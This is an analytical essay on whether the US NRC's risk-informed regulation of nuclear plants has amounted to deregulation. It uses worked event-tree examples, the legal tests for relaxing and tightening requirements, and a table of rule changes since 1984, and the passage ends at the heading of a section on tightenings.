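# Whether Risk-Informed Nuclear Regulation Has Functioned as Deregulation

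## What risk-informed regulation is, and what calling it deregulation would mean

Under risk-informed regulation, officials weigh calculated accident probabilities together with engineering judgement when they set and enforce safety rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear power plants, adopted this approach as general policy in 1995. Until then it had relied mostly on fixed requirements, which a plant had to meet however unlikely the accident. Those requirements stayed in force, but a plant's licence holder could now use risk calculations to argue that some of them did little for safety, and the NRC could use the same kind of calculation to argue that its rules had gaps.

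The policy has had critics on two sides ever since. Watchdog groups say it has served mainly to relax requirements, while the industry says the NRC has been slow to apply it and more willing to add rules than to drop them. The dispute continues. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its reactor licensing rules, with risk-informed alternatives to many older requirements. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In engineering, conservatism means assuming worse conditions than one expects.

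### Fixed rules and calculated probabilities

A deterministic requirement is a fixed rule that a plant must meet whatever the calculated probability of the accident it guards against. Engineers write one by choosing an accident that the plant must survive, which the NRC calls a design-basis event. The best-known is the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. They assume that the pipe breaks and that a piece of emergency equipment also fails, then require the designer to show that the remaining equipment will keep the fuel cool. A safety margin is the distance between the conditions in which equipment operates and those in which it fails. The early rule-writers made these margins wide because they knew little about how a bad accident would unfold. They also relied on defence in depth, which means using successive independent layers of protection (the fuel's metal cladding, the reactor vessel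 and its pipes, the containment building, an evacuation plan) so that no single failure leads to a release of radioactivity.

Even these rules depend partly on likelihood, though they don't quantify it. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) acknowledges, for instance, that the rule-writers left out rupture of the reactor vessel because they thought it too improbable. The NRC's later *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) defines risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. A deterministic analysis explicitly answers only the first and the last.

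Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) tries to answer all three questions with a model that lists accident sequences and calculates how often to expect each one. Researchers published the first major PRA for reactors in 1975. It had little influence on regulation until the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, after which investigators in both main inquiries urged the NRC to use PRA more widely. In 1988 the NRC told every plant owner to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and every owner chose to use a PRA.

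### One event tree in numbers

A PRA is built around the event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum 2000) includes the tree for a small pipe break at a boiling water reactor. David Lochbaum was then the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), the best known of the watchdog groups. A simplified version of his tree, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic.

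Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 200 years of operation, a frequency of 0.005 a year. Water escapes from the reactor, and a high-pressure pump is supposed to replace it. The pump fails one time in 20. If it fails, the operators can lower the pressure in the reactor so that weaker pumps can get water in. They fail to do this in time one time in 100, and the weaker pumps fail one time in 500. The frequency of each sequence of events is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of each later event in the sequence.

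| What happens after the break | Arithmetic | Frequency | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure pump works | 0.005 × 0.95 | 1 in 210 years | Safe |
| Pump fails, operators lower the pressure, weaker pumps work | 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.998 | 1 in 4,000 years | Safe |
| Pump fails, operators lower the pressure, weaker pumps fail | 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.002 | 1 in 2 million years | Damaged |
| Pump fails, operators do not lower the pressure in time | 0.005 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 1 in 400,000 years | Damaged |

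The two paths that end in damage add up to about one accident in 330,000 years. Each probability in the chain is conditional on what has already happened. If the pipe break also floods the room where the weaker pumps stand, one in 500 is the wrong figure for them. Analysts get the conditional figures from a different diagram, the fault tree, which traces the ways a single system can fail. Lochbaum had confused the two kinds of tree, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the experts who advise the NRC, corrected him that autumn in a letter, *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*.

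In a real PRA, analysts build a tree for every starting event they can think of, including large breaks, floods and the loss of outside electricity, and trace thousands of sequences. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the calculated yearly probability that one reactor's core is severely damaged, summed over all the sequences that lead to damage. The NRC's technical definition of core damage involves the core losing its covering of water with no prospect of getting it back soon. Lochbaum illustrates a typical CDF with a figure of 5 in 100,000 a year, or one accident in 20,000 years of running one reactor.

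Core damage need not hurt anybody if the containment building holds. The second number, large early release frequency (LERF), is the calculated yearly probability of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. In the invented case, if the containment failed early in one core-damage accident out of 20, the pipe break would add one large early release in about 6.7 million years. The Advisory Committee called CDF and LERF surrogates. Regulators use them in place of deaths and illnesses, which depend heavily on the site and are very uncertain. Neither surrogate measures late releases. In the NRC's *Briefing on Risk-Informed Part 50, Option 3* (2000), the transcript of a public meeting on 20 June 2000, the agency's research director, Ashok Thadani, reminded the commissioners that a containment can also fail late and still release a great deal of radioactivity.

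The same tree shows how a PRA can support a relaxation. Lochbaum described a case in which the NRC let a licensee test a piece of equipment every quarter instead of every month. Suppose the equipment is the high-pressure pump, and a fifth of its failures are hidden faults that a test would have found. If the licensee tests it a third as often, a hidden fault lasts three times as long on average. The pump's chance of failing rises from 5 per cent to 7 per cent, and core damage from this pipe break becomes more frequent by a little over one in a million a year. For a plant with a CDF of 5 in 100,000, the total rises by about 2.4 per cent. A licensee would call that negligible, and might well be right, but the result depends on the guess about how often the operators fail to lower the pressure. If they fail one time in 20 rather than one in 100, the same change in testing adds more than four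 times as much risk.

### The 1995 policy, and the word "informed"

The NRC's policy statement of August 1995 has four points. The agency would use PRA more in all its work, as far as the methods and data allowed, and in a way that complemented the deterministic approach and supported defence in depth. It would use PRA to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in existing requirements and, "where appropriate", to support new ones. It wanted the calculations to be realistic and their supporting data open to the public. It would use its safety goals and their numerical objectives in judging new requirements for plants in general, but not in deciding individual licence requests.

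The second point raises the question of deregulation. A proposal for a new requirement had to go through the backfit rule, which sets the tests for imposing one on a plant that already has a licence. The NRC set no comparable test for removing conservatism, beyond promising to develop "appropriate procedures". One of the 17 organisations and companies that commented on the draft said it looked biased towards deregulation. Another feared that PRA would instead add a layer of regulation to the existing rules. The NRC answered that it did not mean to replace defence in depth and wanted to focus its effort on matters significant to safety. The policy also required licensees to keep complying with existing rules until the agency revised them.

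The NRC draws a firm distinction between risk-based and risk-informed regulation. In risk-based regulation, decisions rest solely on the calculated risk. The NRC said in 1999 that it did not endorse this approach for reactors because probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) are too uncertain, particularly because nobody can be sure that a model includes every way an accident can happen. In risk-informed regulation, PRA results are considered alongside engineering judgement, defence in depth and safety margins. Under the 1999 definition, those results may show that a rule is too conservative or not conservative enough.

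The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. At the June 2000 meeting, Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield had to correct both the industry's witness and its critic for saying "risk-based" when they meant "risk-informed". The industry's witness had just complained that the staff's draft framework, with its numerical guidelines, looked "more like risk-basing than risk-informing". He did not want a number to become a licence condition. Both industry and watchdogs therefore distrusted a regime in which calculations determine decisions, though they feared different outcomes.

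### Two complaints

The subject that day was a plan to rework the technical core of Part 50, the NRC's reactor rules, in light of PRA. James Riccio, speaking for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called the plan "the deregulation of nuclear safety standards". He attributed it to the opening of electricity markets to competition, not to new knowledge about risk, and said nuclear plants could not compete if they had to obey the existing rules. In his view, the public would bear more risk so that the industry could have less regulation. He told the NRC that it had already removed about 40 per cent of the conditions that force a plant to shut down, and that the industry now wanted to revisit the expensive rules. A former chairman had promised a double-edged sword, but Riccio feared that it "only cuts in one direction", because only tightening a rule required a cost-benefit test.

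Ralph Beedle answered for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. He said an unsafe plant is a major financial risk, so "the last thing we want is deregulation of the safety regulations". The industry wanted "a more rational approach" to rules that in its view had little to do with risk. If the analysis found a gap in the rules, he said, plant operators would be the first to call for closing it. He complained that engineers were spending most of their time on equipment that PRA had shown to be unimportant, because nobody could settle its legal status. One Texas plant had won a relaxation but got no benefit, because other rules still covered the same equipment. Beedle said no manager goes to the chief executive for $10 million to improve a PRA "in order to save 50 cents", and most companies were waiting to see.

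Two months later UCS published Lochbaum's report, which concluded that the industry's risk assessments had serious flaws and that regulators were using them "inappropriately to increase—not reduce—the threat to the American public". Some of his evidence concerned the quality of the PRAs, and some concerned changes the NRC had approved based on them, such as letting a plant in Iowa test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. The Advisory Committee called his central claim "not valid", but agreed that PRAs needed minimum standards and that he had worked from outdated summaries because the current assessments were not public.

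The industry's position has hardly changed in 25 years, though its list of requests has grown. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute says that nothing it recommends "would diminish the high standards that protect the public". It also asks the NRC to eliminate requirements it considers unnecessary, cut the time and staff hours for renewing a licence by more than half, drop some routine inspections, and simplify how the agency grades inspection findings. Whether these changes amount to deregulation depends entirely on which of several definitions of the word is used.

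### Four things the word can mean

The claim that risk-informed regulation has functioned as deregulation might mean that plants now face fewer or looser requirements, that complying costs them less, that the actual risk to the public has risen, or that the NRC has less power to enforce its requirements. Riccio and Lochbaum asserted all four, often together. Beedle and his successors deny that risk has risen, but they openly ask for lighter requirements and lower costs.

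A hypothetical rule shows how the number of requirements, licensees' costs, enforcement and risk can change independently. Suppose every plant must keep a second, specially certified recorder on a tank that plays no part in any accident sequence. The recorder costs each licensee $2 million a year, and removing it from the PRA changes the CDF by one in a billion. If the NRC repeals the rule, there is one fewer requirement and each licensee saves $2 million a year, while the calculated risk is essentially unchanged. Now suppose the NRC repeals the recorder rule but also requires a $50,000 backup battery for a pump that does affect safety. The number of requirements stays the same, costs still fall, and the plant is safer than before. Or suppose the agency keeps every rule but stops inspecting the batteries. The requirements are the same, but enforcement is weaker, and the risk may be higher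 after some years of neglected batteries.

Commissioner Edward McGaffigan argued for repealing rules like the recorder rule. He told Riccio that if a rule adds nothing to safety, removing it leaves the margin unchanged: "X minus zero is still X". Riccio doubted that such rules added nothing, since a rule would not be on the books unless somebody had found a safety benefit in it. McGaffigan replied that many rules had been adopted on the votes of three commissioners and some educated guessing. Merrifield added that the guesses had been cautious because the agency had lacked data, which it was now spending $40 million a year to collect. Commissioner Douglas Weaver made much the same argument at the agency's 2026 conference. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reported him as saying that half a century of advances might let the NRC and the industry relax some of the large design margins.

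McGaffigan's algebra is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. The zero comes from a PRA, which counts only the sequences its analysts thought to include. The old rules were broad partly to cover what nobody had thought of, and a calculation cannot easily account for that benefit. Small changes also accumulate. Riccio granted that the calculation might hold for one shutdown condition, but pointed to the length of the list. However, a rule that protects against nothing still takes up time that people could spend on something that matters, and the CDF does not reflect that lost time either.

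### The tests, and what to compare with

Any test of these claims needs a baseline, which could be either the old rules as they were actually enforced or the old rules fully enforced. Fire protection shows why the choice matters. Riccio told the NRC that it had promised Congress in 1992 that plants would rely on temporary fire measures for about six months, and that eight years later they still did. He said the agency and the industry were now proposing to risk-inform regulations that had "never really been enforced". Suppose, with invented figures again, that fire would add 1 in 100,000 a year to the CDF of a plant that fully obeyed the old rules, that it adds 4 in 100,000 as the plant actually runs, and that a new risk-informed programme would bring it to 2 in 100,000. The programme would halve the fire risk compared with actual practice but double it compared with full compliance, so each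 side can choose the baseline that supports its case.

If deregulation means fewer or looser requirements, the evidence is the record of rule changes and licence amendments. The charge holds up if the decisions that relied on PRA relaxed requirements much more than they tightened them, counting both the number and weight of the changes, and if the NRC would not have granted the relaxations without PRA. The second condition was at issue when Riccio cited the 40 per cent cut in shutdown conditions and McGaffigan answered that the agency had never claimed to have made most of those cuts on risk-informed grounds. The baseline is the old text of the requirements, so enforcement does not affect the comparison, but the starting date does. A count that starts in 1995 misses the new rules that PRA had earlier helped to justify, among them the one on station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current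 power at a plant. The Advisory Committee thought that the gap in time between PRA's use for adding burdens and its use for removing them had created a "false impression" that removal was its main purpose.

Counting entries is crude as well. In June 2000 the NRC's staff were reworking the rule on hydrogen, a gas that damaged fuel gives off and that can explode inside the containment. They were considering dropping the requirement for devices that slowly recombine the gas with oxygen, and no longer holding hydrogen monitors to the strictest equipment standard. They were also considering requiring the igniters at some plants, which burn the gas off before it can build up, to work during a station blackout. With two relaxations and one tightening, the package would count as deregulation, but whether it would leave the public worse off depends on how much each change affects safety.

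Cost is easier to measure, but a fall in cost is weaker evidence of deregulation. Savings should be measured against what licensees actually spent under the old rules, because a company that never complied with a rule saves nothing when it is removed. The charge of deregulation holds up if savings are large after subtracting the price of the PRA work, but not if the analysis costs more than it saves or few licensees apply. Yet the NRC was open about this aim. In early 1999 congressional auditors reported in *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach* that the NRC believed a risk-informed approach would reduce unnecessary burden and cost without reducing safety. Savings can also have causes other than looser regulation. Lochbaum pointed out that the average refuelling shutdown had shrunk from 101 days in 1990 to about 51 in 1998, and he linked this to the pressure to run plants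 more cheaply. Merrifield told the June 2000 meeting that shorter shutdowns were in some instances a sign of better planning, and he cited Lochbaum himself for the point.

The public cares about actual risk, which is by far the hardest of the four to observe. Core damage is too rare for a count of accidents to be useful. A fleet of 100 reactors, each with a CDF of 1 in 20,000, would average one such accident every 200 years. At double the risk, it would average one every 100 years. The chance of getting through 25 years without an accident is about 88 per cent in the safer fleet and 78 per cent in the more dangerous one, so 25 years without an accident is almost no help in telling which fleet we have. The evidence has to come from lesser events, such as equipment failures and near misses, and from calculations by people who did not stand to gain from the answer. The licensees' own PRAs are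 not enough to refute the charge of deregulation, because their reliability is part of what the watchdogs dispute. The charge would gain support if near misses became more common or more serious where the NRC had relaxed its rules, and lose support if they stayed level or fell there while other conditions were much the same. A general improvement across the industry would not refute it, since plants may have become safer for other reasons and might have become safer still under the old rules. This test should be run against both baselines.

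The power to enforce is the least visible of the four. In 1995 the NRC said it did not support using PRA results to define the severity of a violation. By 2000 it had introduced significance determination, a procedure that grades an inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, largely by the risk it added. Riccio complained that the new oversight system "handcuffs the regulator", because inspectors who saw a problem could no longer simply act on it. Merrifield thought inspectors now looked harder at some areas they had neglected and spent less time on others that did not deserve it. A rule can lose force in this way without any change to its text. According to Lochbaum, when a plant was found to be violating a safety rule, the NRC consulted the calculated probabilities and usually let the plant run until the next convenient shutdown. Riccio's complaint would be supported if staff had wanted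 to act on violations but could not, or acted late, because they could not show enough calculated risk. It would be weakened if the NRC had acted on serious findings as promptly and firmly as before. The fair comparison is with the agency's earlier enforcement, since measuring against perfect enforcement would blame PRA for laxity that came before it.

The two complaints can both be true, although both sides have usually talked as if they couldn't. The NRC could have granted relaxations slowly, at great expense and to few plants, even if relaxations were nearly all it granted.

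| Sense of "deregulation" | What the watchdogs' claim predicts | What the industry's claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer or looser requirements | Decisions that used PRA relax far more than they tighten | Relaxations are few and slow; new requirements get through more easily |
| Lower cost of compliance | Large savings, with the most expensive rules going first | Small savings once the PRA is paid for; few licensees apply |
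| Higher actual risk | More risk than under the old rules, above all if fully enforced | Risk level or falling as effort moves to what matters |
| Weaker power to enforce | Staff find violations and cannot act, or act late | Firm action on serious findings, less time spent on trivial ones |

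## The legal tests for relaxing and for tightening a requirement

A licensee that wants a requirement relaxed must convince the NRC that the change would add little risk. To tighten a requirement, the NRC must show that the change would substantially improve safety and be worth its cost. James Riccio of Public Citizen based much of his case on this difference. The two tests do favor relaxation, though not quite in the way he described, mainly because licensees choose which changes to propose.

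### How a licensee obtains a relaxation

Every plant has a licensing basis, the requirements and commitments that bind that particular plant. To change it, the licensee applies for a licence amendment, or for an exemption if the change would break one of the NRC's general rules. It can support the application with a PRA but doesn't have to. If it does, it normally follows Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998. The third revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), has five principles:

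1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the licensee is asking for an exemption from one of them.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and fits the NRC's safety goals, under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the other risks people face.
5. The licensee monitors the effects of the change afterwards.

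The licensee must justify its methods and data as well as its result. For the fourth principle, the guide sets numerical limits on how much a single change may add to the plant's CDF and LERF.

| How the NRC treats the request | Added CDF per year | Added LERF per year |
|---|---|---|
| Increase is very small; normally considered whatever the plant's total | Under 1 in a million | Under 1 in 10 million |
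| Increase is small; considered if the plant's total is low enough | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, with total CDF under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, with total LERF under 1 in 100,000 |
| Not normally considered | Over 1 in 100,000 | Over 1 in a million |

The switch to quarterly pump tests in the earlier example falls at the bottom of the middle row. Even with the more pessimistic guess about the operators, the increase is about 5 in a million, and the request is still eligible. Commissioner McGaffigan quoted the two upper limits at the NRC's June 2000 meeting and said he had knowingly approved applying them plant by plant. Ralph Beedle of the Nuclear Energy Institute accepted them for a proposed change but did not accept a fixed limit on each plant's total CDF.

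Licensees seeking exemptions could also use the age of the rules. William Travers, who headed the NRC's staff, explained how in a December 1998 policy paper, *Options for Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (Travers 1998, SECY-98-300). He argued that the NRC might be able to grant an exemption that increased risk if nobody had considered quantitative risk information when writing the rule. The new information would count as a "material circumstance" that the rule-writers had missed. Since most of the old rules predate PRA, the argument could apply widely. But Travers added that if the NRC gave many plants exemptions that together changed the basic character of their requirements, it would in effect be rewriting the rules, and should do so openly through rulemaking.

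### How the NRC imposes a tightening

The NRC has no comparable shortcut for tightening requirements. Under the backfit rule, it must normally show that a new requirement would bring a substantial increase in the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. A cheap fix with a small benefit can therefore fail the first test even if the benefit exceeds the cost.

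There are two main exceptions. The NRC can impose a requirement without weighing costs if it is necessary for adequate protection, the level of safety that the law demands. It can also act without a backfit analysis to bring a plant into compliance with rules, licence terms or written commitments that already bind it. For example, if an emergency pump has never delivered the flow that the licence specifies, the NRC can order a repair under the compliance exception.

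Neither exception helps much with the kind of gap that a PRA is good at finding. Suppose an analysis shows that, at a plant that obeys every rule, a burst firefighting pipe could flood a room and knock out the emergency electricity supply. There is no violation to correct, so the compliance exception doesn't apply. To use the other exception, the NRC would have to find that a plant in full compliance is not adequately safe. That finding would be awkward, because the agency mostly treats compliance as evidence of adequate protection. Its research director, Ashok Thadani, told the NRC's June 2000 meeting that adequate protection "basically means substantial compliance with existing regulations". A requirement to fix the flooding problem would normally have to pass both parts of the backfit rule.

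Travers said that this "sets a high threshold" for staff who want to pursue severe-accident risks with a licensee that hasn't asked for a risk-informed change. No rule required licensees to submit a risk analysis with an ordinary application, although the NRC could ask for one if it had reason to doubt adequate protection. As a result, licensees tended to submit risk calculations when they expected them to help. When a commenter on a separate set of guidelines proposed adding a guideline for increasing safety, the NRC replied that it already had a process for adding requirements, subject to the backfit rule, and that duplicating it would be inefficient.

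### Why the NRC made risk-informed rules voluntary

Riccio complained to the commissioners that only tightenings face a cost-benefit test, and said that a relaxation did not have to meet "any standard whatsoever". The second claim is wrong, because the five principles are a standard that the licensee must meet. But he was right that none of the five requires the savings to be worth the added risk. He also said that the NRC had made its programme voluntary because the programme could not pass the agency's backfit rule.

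The NRC itself gave him support on this. Travers had considered whether to require every licensee to adopt the risk-informed version of Part 50, and warned that it "may be very difficult to show" that the changes, "in any form", would substantially increase protection. The alternative was to show that the changes were necessary for adequate protection, which would mean arguing that the existing rules no longer provided it. Travers called this the more fundamental objection to a mandatory programme, but he had others. The industry would probably fight to limit any changes it could not refuse. Some licensees had little PRA expertise, and some plants were too near the end of their lives to recover the expense. Imposing sweeping changes might also suggest to the public that existing plants were less safe than they should be.

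Riccio concluded that the programme had no matching safety benefit. His conclusion goes further than the admission, since a benefit can be real without being substantial in the legal sense, and Travers expected the first phase to lead to much better safety decisions. Still, making the programme voluntary meant less oversight. Licensees had identified more than 500 possible safety enhancements in their own searches for weaknesses. The NRC's staff had promised to check on these, but would consider overseeing them only to the extent that they met the backfit rule. Travers noted that a mandatory programme would have brought the important ones under proper oversight.

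He was also worried about what he called "cherry picking". A licensee might cut quality checks on the unimportant parts of its emergency power system while giving no extra attention to a backup gas turbine that the rules did not cover but the PRA had shown to be important. That would reduce the burden where the rules were excessive without adding requirements where they were too weak, which Travers said was incompatible with the intent of risk-informed regulation. As a compromise, his staff proposed making adoption voluntary but requiring any licensee that opted in to take the whole set of new requirements.

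The commissioners accepted the first half of this and rejected the second. They thought it was too early to decide, and that a ban on picking and choosing would make it harder to recruit plants for the trials (Vietti-Cook 1999, *Staff Requirements*). This practical judgement was probably correct about the trials, but it left the problem that the staff had identified unresolved.

The issue returned with the rule on hydrogen. Thomas King, an NRC research manager, asked the June 2000 meeting whether the agency should put the relaxations and the one tightening through the backfit rule separately or as a package. Commissioner Merrifield was suspicious of packages and wanted an assurance, which King gave, that the staff would not use savings in one place to "slip in some additional requirements" in another. The concern was reasonable, because the NRC's *Practice and procedure*, a notice on how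 to analyse individual requirements, acknowledged that the net benefit of one requirement could support another that was not worth its cost. According to the same notice, the staff recommended in September 2000 that licensees should not be able to adopt only parts of the hydrogen alternative, and the Commission agreed in January 2001. A plant could still keep the old rule, however, and the decision concerned alternatives written into the regulations. A licensee applying under Regulatory Guide 1.174 still chose which changes to propose.

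### Ten possible changes at one plant

An example with invented figures shows why the choice matters. A plant has a CDF of 2 in 100,000 a year and 20 years left to run. Its PRA identifies ten possible changes, each of which would change the CDF by 5 in 10 million a year. Five are relaxations that raise the CDF and save $200,000 a year each. The other five are improvements that lower it, at a one-time cost of $3 million each.

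If the licensee makes all ten changes, the risk is unchanged and the licensee saves a net $5 million over the 20 years. If it can choose, it will do better financially by making only the five relaxations, which saves $20 million. The CDF then rises by 2.5 in a million a year, or 12.5 per cent, though each relaxation on its own falls into the "very small" row of the NRC's table.

The NRC probably could not order the improvements. If a core-damage accident costs society $100 billion on average, counting the loss of the plant, the evacuation and the clean-up, lowering the CDF by 5 in 10 million prevents $50,000 of expected damage a year. Over 20 years that comes to $1 million, ignoring the usual discount for future benefits, against a cost of $3 million. The improvements therefore fail the cost test unless the average accident costs more than $300 billion. They would probably fail the other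 test whatever they cost, because the NRC can hardly describe a decrease of this size as substantial if it regards an equal increase as very small.

The NRC also could not easily order all ten changes together. Cost is no obstacle, since the package saves money, but total risk stays the same, so the package doesn't provide the substantial increase in protection that the backfit rule requires. The rule therefore prevents the NRC from imposing a rebalancing that would leave a plant just as safe and cheaper to run, which is the difficulty Travers described. The NRC has to offer the changes instead, and unless it requires the licensee to accept all or none of them, the licensee can take only the half that saves it money.

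Riccio asked for equal treatment, meaning that relaxations should face a cost-benefit test too. All five relaxations in this example would pass easily, because each saves $4 million over 20 years and adds $1 million in expected accident costs. They would fail only if the average accident cost more than $400 billion. At the assumed cost of $100 billion, a relaxation adding this much risk would fail only if it saved less than $50,000 a year, and few licensees would bother to apply for one.

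For larger increases in risk, his remedy could make matters worse from his point of view. A relaxation that added 2 in 100,000 to the yearly CDF and saved $10 million a year would pass a cost-benefit test, because it would add only $2 million a year in expected damage, but under Regulatory Guide 1.174 the NRC would not normally consider it. The guide discusses something close to the backfit rule in reverse, which would let licensees drop any measure beyond adequate protection that did not substantially reduce risk or was not worth its continuing cost. The NRC acknowledged that it could do this in theory, but it chose to allow only small increases in risk because the calculations were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging.

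Thadani raised a related problem in June 2000, after the Nuclear Energy Institute had hinted in a letter that adequate protection should be the sole basis for revising the rules. He asked what would happen to rules, such as the one on station blackout, that the NRC had adopted as improvements worth their cost. The existing tests are stricter on large relaxations than equal treatment would be, but Riccio's stronger complaint was that the NRC had begun to allow even minimal increases in risk. To prevent them, the NRC would have to refuse any increase or require a matching improvement for each one.

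### What limits the increase

The example so far assumes that the NRC looks at each change on its own. Regulatory Guide 1.174 also calls for tracking the cumulative effect of successive changes and considering it in later decisions. Added together, the five relaxations would total 2.5 in a million, which falls in the middle row of the table. The plant would still qualify, because its total CDF would be far below 1 in 10,000. It could make 15 more changes of the same size before the total reached 1 in 100,000, and by then its CDF would be 50 percent higher than at the start. Tracking can stop small increases from accumulating without limit, but it doesn't bring about the five improvements.

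The NRC evidently foresaw the problem, because its staff wrote in a guide that they expect licensees to use risk analysis to find opportunities to reduce risk "and not just to eliminate requirements". However, licensees are not obliged to follow NRC guides.

The fifth principle, monitoring, is more useful for some equipment than for others. If a pump fails more often after the licensee reduces testing, the increase should appear in the test records within a few years, and the licensee can return to the old schedule. But a large pipe may never break in the life of the plant, so if a relaxation rests on a mistaken estimate of how often such pipes break, monitoring is unlikely to reveal the mistake in time.

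Defence in depth is a separate condition, so a licensee cannot justify removing a layer of protection with a low calculated risk alone. How separate it is in practice depends on how reviewers apply it. In a conference session transcribed in the NRC's *Making Effective Decisions in Using Defense in Depth, Safety Margins, and Risk!* (2022), Doug True, the Nuclear Energy Institute's chief nuclear officer, argued that reviewers should consider calculated risk, defence in depth and safety margins together rather than as three tests to pass in sequence. His example was the response to the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, when the NRC and the industry decided there was too much uncertainty to set a numerical cut-off for rare disasters and instead added another layer of backup equipment. Defence in depth led to tighter requirements in that case. Considering everything together could also loosen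 requirements if reviewers let a low calculated risk make up for a thinner layer of protection, which they could not do if a licensee had to pass each test separately.

True's other point counters the assumption that licensees choose only the profitable changes. He said that more plants than he could count had complied with the regulations, found an important risk through their PRA, and fixed it voluntarily. Several had discovered that firefighting pipes could flood equipment and affect the power supply, a problem much like the one above that the NRC would struggle to address under the backfit rule. The financial risk that Beedle had described gives managers a reason to make such fixes. If the licensee in the example made two of the five improvements, the CDF would rise by 7.5 per cent instead of 12.5 per cent, and if it made all five, the CDF would not rise.

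True spoke for the industry and gave no figures for how often this happens, so his account doesn't establish how large the effect is, and neither does the law. The law gives licensees a profitable way to get requirements relaxed and makes it difficult for the NRC to tighten them, which creates a tendency for risk to drift upwards. Whether risk has actually risen depends on which changes licensees made, including voluntary ones. Some relaxations add no measurable risk, and a few may reduce it.

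The industry also has a legal complaint, that a fixed rule still applies even where its calculated safety value is negligible. In 1996 the South Texas Project, the plant whose fruitless relaxation Beedle described, asked the NRC to let it reduce quality checks on equipment that its risk analysis showed to be unimportant. The NRC agreed the following year. Travers reported that some rules still stood in the way, including those on resistance to earthquakes and to harsh conditions inside the plant, and the licensee had to plan another round of exemptions.

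Twenty years later, *Achieving Modern Risk-Informed Regulation* (McCree, 2018) reported the same complaint from both licensees and the NRC's own staff, who believed that current practice led to "undue effort on matters of low safety significance". Victor McCree, then the head of the staff, said the NRC would have to accept more risk and uncertainty in areas that mattered little to safety.

Riccio's comparison leaves out an advantage that existing requirements have. The NRC must satisfy the backfit rule when it imposes a new requirement, but it does not have to show that its older ones would pass the same test. Each of the five relaxations in the example would remove a requirement that costs the licensee $200,000 a year and prevents $50,000 of expected damage. That requirement would fail the test if the NRC proposed it today as a cost-justified improvement. Because it is already in force,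 the plant must comply with it until the licensee pays for the analysis and wins an exemption or amendment, or the NRC changes the rule.

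## The record of rules and licence changes since 1984

The legal tests make it easier to relax a requirement than to tighten one, and the NRC's main rules and programmes since 1984 show roughly how often it has done each. Until 1995 the agency used PRA mainly to add requirements, and since then mainly to offer relaxations. But the largest effect on core damage risk that it has estimated for any of these measures came from a tightening in 1988.

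The table includes actions that applied to plants in general, or were open to them, and that the NRC justified or designed using calculated accident probabilities. It classifies each action by how it changed what licensees had to do. A tightening added or strengthened a duty, a relaxation removed or loosened one or let licensees do so, and a mixed action did both on a large scale. The classification does not consider the effect on risk, so a relaxation could in principle leave a plant safer.

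| Date | Action | Direction | What changed | Estimated effect on risk | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Rule on failure to shut down (ATWS) | Tightening | Separate equipment to shut down or cool a reactor whose control rods fail to go in | Staff target: core damage from this cause about 1 in 100,000 a year | Yes |
| 1985 | Pressure-vessel rule | Tightening | Limits on how brittle a vessel may become | Vessel failure below 5 in a million a year | Yes |
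| 1988 | Station blackout rule | Tightening | Plants must keep the core cool for hours without alternating current | Average CDF down by 3.2 in 100,000 a year | Yes |
| 1988 | Plant-by-plant examinations | Tightening | Owners search for severe-accident weaknesses | No single figure | Search yes, fixes no |
| 1991 | Maintenance rule | Tightening | Licensees monitor whether their maintenance works | No single figure | Yes |
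| September 1995 | Containment leak tests | Relaxation | Whole-building test every 10 years, later 15, instead of three times in 10 | "Imperceptible" increase | No |
| From 1998 | Outage times and test intervals | Relaxation | Licensees calculate some limits that used to be fixed | Small increase allowed at each plant | No |
| 1999 | Maintenance rule amendment | Tightening | Licensees must assess and manage risk before maintenance | No single figure | Yes |
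| 2003 | Combustible gas rule | Relaxation | No more recombiners; lower standard for gas monitors | None, or a slight increase | No |
| 2004 | Fire protection under NFPA 805 | Mixed | Fire PRA can replace fixed separation rules; many plants also modified | Differs by plant | No |
| 2004 | Equipment rule (50.69) | Relaxation | Fewer special controls on safety equipment of low importance | Small increase allowed | No |
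| 2005–2016 | Pipe-break rule (50.46a) | Abandoned relaxation | Nothing | None | – |
| 2010 | Alternative pressure-vessel rule (50.61a) | Relaxation | Looser limits on brittleness | Vessel cracking below 1 in a million a year | No |
| 2023 | Emergency-planning rule | Relaxation | New kinds of reactor may have smaller emergency zones | None at existing large plants | No |

The table omits two borderline cases. One is the NRC's 1985 requirement for igniters at plants with weaker containments, which was mainly a response to Three Mile Island and was confirmed by PRAs only later. The other is the 40 per cent cut in shutdown conditions that James Riccio of Public Citizen complained about, because the NRC did not claim to have made most of it on risk-informed grounds. The table also omits licence amendments at single plants, which would probably add far more relaxations than tightenings because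 licensees choose what to apply for.

### The tightenings

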